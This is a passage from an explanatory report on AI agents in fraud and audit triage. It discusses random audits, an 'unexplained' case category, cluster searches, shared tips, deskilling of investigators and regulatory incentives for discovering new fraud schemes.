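Exploration cost about $2 million, or 5 percent of the money found, though this difference may be due to chance. The weighted method has almost no bias, but its estimates vary so much that any one of them would typically be further off than an estimate based only on the highest predictions. Keeping a tenth of the audits random gave the smallest errors overall, but those errors are not guaranteed to average out to zero. Henderson and colleagues prefer the unbiased method because public agencies often need an estimate they can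 defend statistically.

Choosing only the highest predictions worked well here, unlike at country T's customs. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the model made enough errors, and the tax returns varied enough, for it to explore by accident. They warn that accidental exploration might not be enough with more taxpayers and a larger audit budget.

The IRS has since started to use AI in its research audits, but it also runs far fewer of them. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, the annual sample fell from 14,200 returns in 2015 to 3,400 in 2016, mostly for lack of resources, and has usually been about 4,000 since. The AI pilot began with returns for 2019. For one sample of 1,500 returns a year, the IRS groups returns by how much they might reveal about kinds of evasion that are new or that recent research audits have not encountered, then draws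 at random from each group. A second sample, usually 2,500 returns, targets large underpayments.

This is one of the few official programmes designed partly to find new schemes, but GAO does not say how many, if any, the programme has found. In May 2025, IRS officials said that work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of competing priorities.

### Checks on automatic decisions

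Random checks can also reduce the total amount of human review, up to a point. Deng simulated an online payment system that can approve payments automatically only where recent random checks have found little enough fraud, and leaves the rest to people. With random checks on 5 percent of payments, people had to review 27.0 percent of all payments, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Checking 10 percent reduced the total to 23.2 percent. At 20 and 30 percent, the total rose to 29.5 and 37.6 percent, because the checks took more time than they saved. The best rate varied between datasets and with how long it took to learn the true outcomes.

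On one day in the simulation, the system approved 2,777 payments and people checked 308 of them. Of the approved payments, 41 were fraudulent, so on average the checks would have included four or five of the frauds. If all 41 had belonged to a new scheme, an investigator who recognised those few might have had enough to write a typology. But Deng measured fraud of every kind and did not test whether the checks would reveal a new kind.

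### An outcome for unexplained cases

An agent also needs a way to report that it doesn't understand a case. A third outcome, "unexplained", would cover cases that match no typology but lack a good innocent explanation. An agent could use it for the student's refunds, much as Chinese hospitals used the category for pneumonia of unknown cause.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice for a related task, using language models to search the records of other AI systems for problems. It suggests starting with a broad question, such as "identify any errors", and offering an "other" category that requires an explanation, so that new patterns can surface. It also recommends sampling rare but important categories more heavily. This advice comes from current practice, not from an experiment comparing systems with and without an "other"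 category. In fraud triage, the nearest evidence is AIDA's success when it treated an empty search as a gap, and the fall in recall when a prompt turned low confidence into a verdict of "benign".

The main drawback is the extra work for reviewers. If the agent marked just 2 percent of the closed cases in the invented month as unexplained, reviewers would have 189 more to read, a third more than before. Without time set aside for them, these cases would probably sit unread, which is little better than closing them. Developers also have to score the agent fairly. If they compare its answers with old decisions to close or escalate, every "unexplained" counts as an error, and they will tune the agent to stop using that label.

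A second reader with an open instruction can catch what the first leaves out, as in Shin's radiology test, though it also raises some false alerts. A reader with different training may add more than another copy of the same model. In an IRS pilot that GAO describes, two groups of examiners independently reviewed returns with income above $30 million. The specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different issues than the regular research examiners did.

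The IRS estimates that even its careful research examiners miss nearly half of the tax that individuals underreport. It calculates this by comparing examiners with a hypothetical best examiner, so the estimate excludes any kind of evasion that every examiner misses.

### Searching across cases

Some schemes can be detected only by looking at many cases together, as with the requests for pentamidine in 1981. Suppose 2 percent of a bank's customers receive a refund in a given month for something they did not buy through the bank. One such refund is very weak evidence of a scheme. But if the same few phones are used to log in to 40 accounts, the bank would expect about one of those accounts to receive such a refund that month, and 12 would be very hard to explain by chance.

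In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for this kind of search. A language model summarises each conversation with Claude, and the system groups similar summaries and gives each group a title. Nobody has to specify the groups in advance. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although the individual conversations looked acceptable. To protect users' privacy, Clio leaves out groups below a minimum size, so it could miss a new scheme with few members.

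*FRAUDGUESS* (2025) applies a similar idea to financial records. Fraudsters often repeat the same actions in quick succession or through several accounts they control, so the method looks for very small, tight clusters of similar behaviour. It then displays the clusters for investigators to judge.

A digital bank in Hong Kong found such a pattern by starting from a single case. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), from the city's banking regulator, describes how several employees examined one mule account in detail, including the photographs the customer had submitted. The same unknown person appeared in the facial records of several fraudulent account holders. Similar furniture, a similar moving vehicle or several phones in view linked more than 200 accounts. The bank then trained models to look for these signs when people open accounts, and reports that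 it now detects 30 percent more mule accounts. Mule accounts were a known type of fraud, but the bank had not checked photographs for these signs before. Employees noticed the signs first, and software then made it possible to search a million images.

Searching for clusters also produces false alarms, because there are so many ways to group accounts. A bank that tests 10,000 possible groups, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm for each, would get about 100 false clusters. New York's health department had the same problem when it considered analysing more age groups and symptoms. Harmless groups can also look suspicious, such as students who open accounts in the same week at the same university and behave alike. An agent could discard the obvious coincidences, but it would need access to many customers' records at once, which would increase the harm if someone misused the agent or broke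 into it.

### Tips and shared information

Tips exposed by far the most frauds in ACFE's survey, and searching a bank's own records cannot replace them. A customer who reports that a recruiter offered money for the use of an account may be describing a scheme before it triggers any alert. Organisations therefore need a channel for such reports that doesn't sort them by known fraud type. Someone also needs the time and authority to follow up, since the SEC received a good analysis of Madoff's fund and still failed to act on it.

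Agents could help by reading every complaint and searching closed cases for similar facts. The drawbacks are false or malicious tips, and the risk that an agent summarises a strange report in familiar terms and leaves out the part that mattered.

Banks can also warn one another. Suppose each of ten banks has an independent 10 percent chance of recognising a new scheme in a given month. If they share what they find, the chance that at least one recognises it and warns the rest that month is about 65 percent. But if all ten use the same model and the same typologies, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance could stay close to 10 percent.

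Hong Kong has had a partnership between banks, police and the regulator since 2017, and a platform for sharing between banks since 2023. HKMA credits this cooperation with better results, but does not separate new schemes from known ones in those results. It quotes the researcher Nick Maxwell, who says most such partnerships worldwide still rely mainly on regular meetings. More advanced ones analyse pooled data, which may reveal schemes that no member can see alone, as the payment operator's risk scores did in Project Hertha. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one bank wrongly lists a customer as a mule and the others close the customer's accounts, their decisions may look like independent evidence that the customer is a mule.

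### Keeping people able to investigate

All these safeguards need people who can investigate a case without a typology, and heavy use of AI might weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, with direct evidence that doctors lose skill.

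Researchers examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after an AI detection tool was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 percent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

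This is a worrying result, but the study did not assign doctors or patients at random. According to the review, the season, an existing trend or a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. For example, doctors might have started to use the AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt.

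Training with AI may have the opposite effect on beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with such a tool later scored better on quality measures when they worked independently. The study included only six doctors, so it isn't conclusive either.

Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for fraud investigators or security analysts. Their situation differs because they have to detect new schemes, whereas adenomas are a familiar target. Markopolos and Freund both relied on knowing how something normally behaves, and new analysts who see only what an agent escalates may never learn what ordinary cases look like.

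Random reviews of closed cases would give investigators some of this practice, if they reach their own verdict before reading the agent's. An organisation could also have them handle a small share of new cases without AI, and compare the proportion of planted threats they catch from year to year. Both measures would slow the work down. A regional bank in HKMA's case studies retrained staff, who had mainly applied rules, as analysts and investigators. The case study does not measure how well they do the new work.

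### What the rules reward

US banks must report transactions they cannot explain, whether or not they match a known scheme. UK and EU rules similarly require firms to examine unusual transactions that have no apparent economic or lawful purpose.

Supervisors' examinations of individual banks are mostly confidential, so it is harder to establish what they reward in practice. The incentives probably favour looking for known schemes. An examiner can easily check whether a bank has a control for each published scheme, but can't check for a scheme that nobody has described. A bank that reopens closed cases may also create proof that it failed to report something. US agencies tried to ease this fear in 2018 by stating that a pilot programme that exposes gaps in a bank's controls will not necessarily lead to action against the bank, but that wording may not reassure compliance officers much.

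Hong Kong's guidance puts more emphasis on discovering new threats. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) calls fixed sets of rules increasingly insufficient and wants banks to recalibrate their models as threats emerge. It also tells banks to create safe conditions for experiments and accept some failures. But it asks boards to look for better detection, fewer unnecessary alerts, faster investigations, more useful reports and a focus on higher-risk activity, all of which a bank could achieve without discovering any new schemes.

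The history of the IRS's research audits suggests that a specific legal duty would work better than encouragement. US agencies must produce statistically valid estimates of improper payments. When the IRS cut its research sample in 2016, it kept only the audits it needed for those estimates. Banks have no comparable duty to estimate what they miss, so they can easily cut random reviews.

### Whether automation pays for discovery

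The strongest argument for automating triage is that it could free enough staff time for all of this. Agents can also read every case, including the ones people never had time for. If triage takes a person ten minutes per case, 10,000 cases a month take about 1,670 hours. If agents save 80 percent of that time, a tenth of the saving is enough for about 270 half-hour reviews a month, more than the 50 a week in the earlier example.

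Automation can improve detection. A global bank in HKMA's case studies replaced a rule-based system with an AI model that monitors over a billion transactions a month. The bank reports 60 percent fewer false positives, two to four times as much suspicious activity detected, and investigations that take about half as long. Another large bank looked at customers whom its new model rated high-risk but its old rules had rated medium-risk. It sent 70 percent of them for investigation and ended its relationship with 40 percent.

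These gains are much larger than any random review could produce, and a bank with limited money might reasonably automate first. But neither bank says how much of the newly detected activity came from schemes not already on a list, and the second was looking for money mules and shell companies, both well-known types. Ending a customer relationship also doesn't prove that the customer committed a crime.

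There is even less evidence that organisations spend the time they save on looking for new threats. The global bank says its investigators can now concentrate on higher-risk cases, meaning those the model already scores highly. FNBO reports faster research on its alerts but gives no figure for how its staff use the extra time. At the IRS, AI has helped a smaller research programme choose its audits better, but the programme has not been restored to its former size. To show that automation helps it discover new threats, a bank could publish the hours its agents saved, the hours its staff then spent on closed and unexplained cases, and the number of schemes they added to the typology library as a result.
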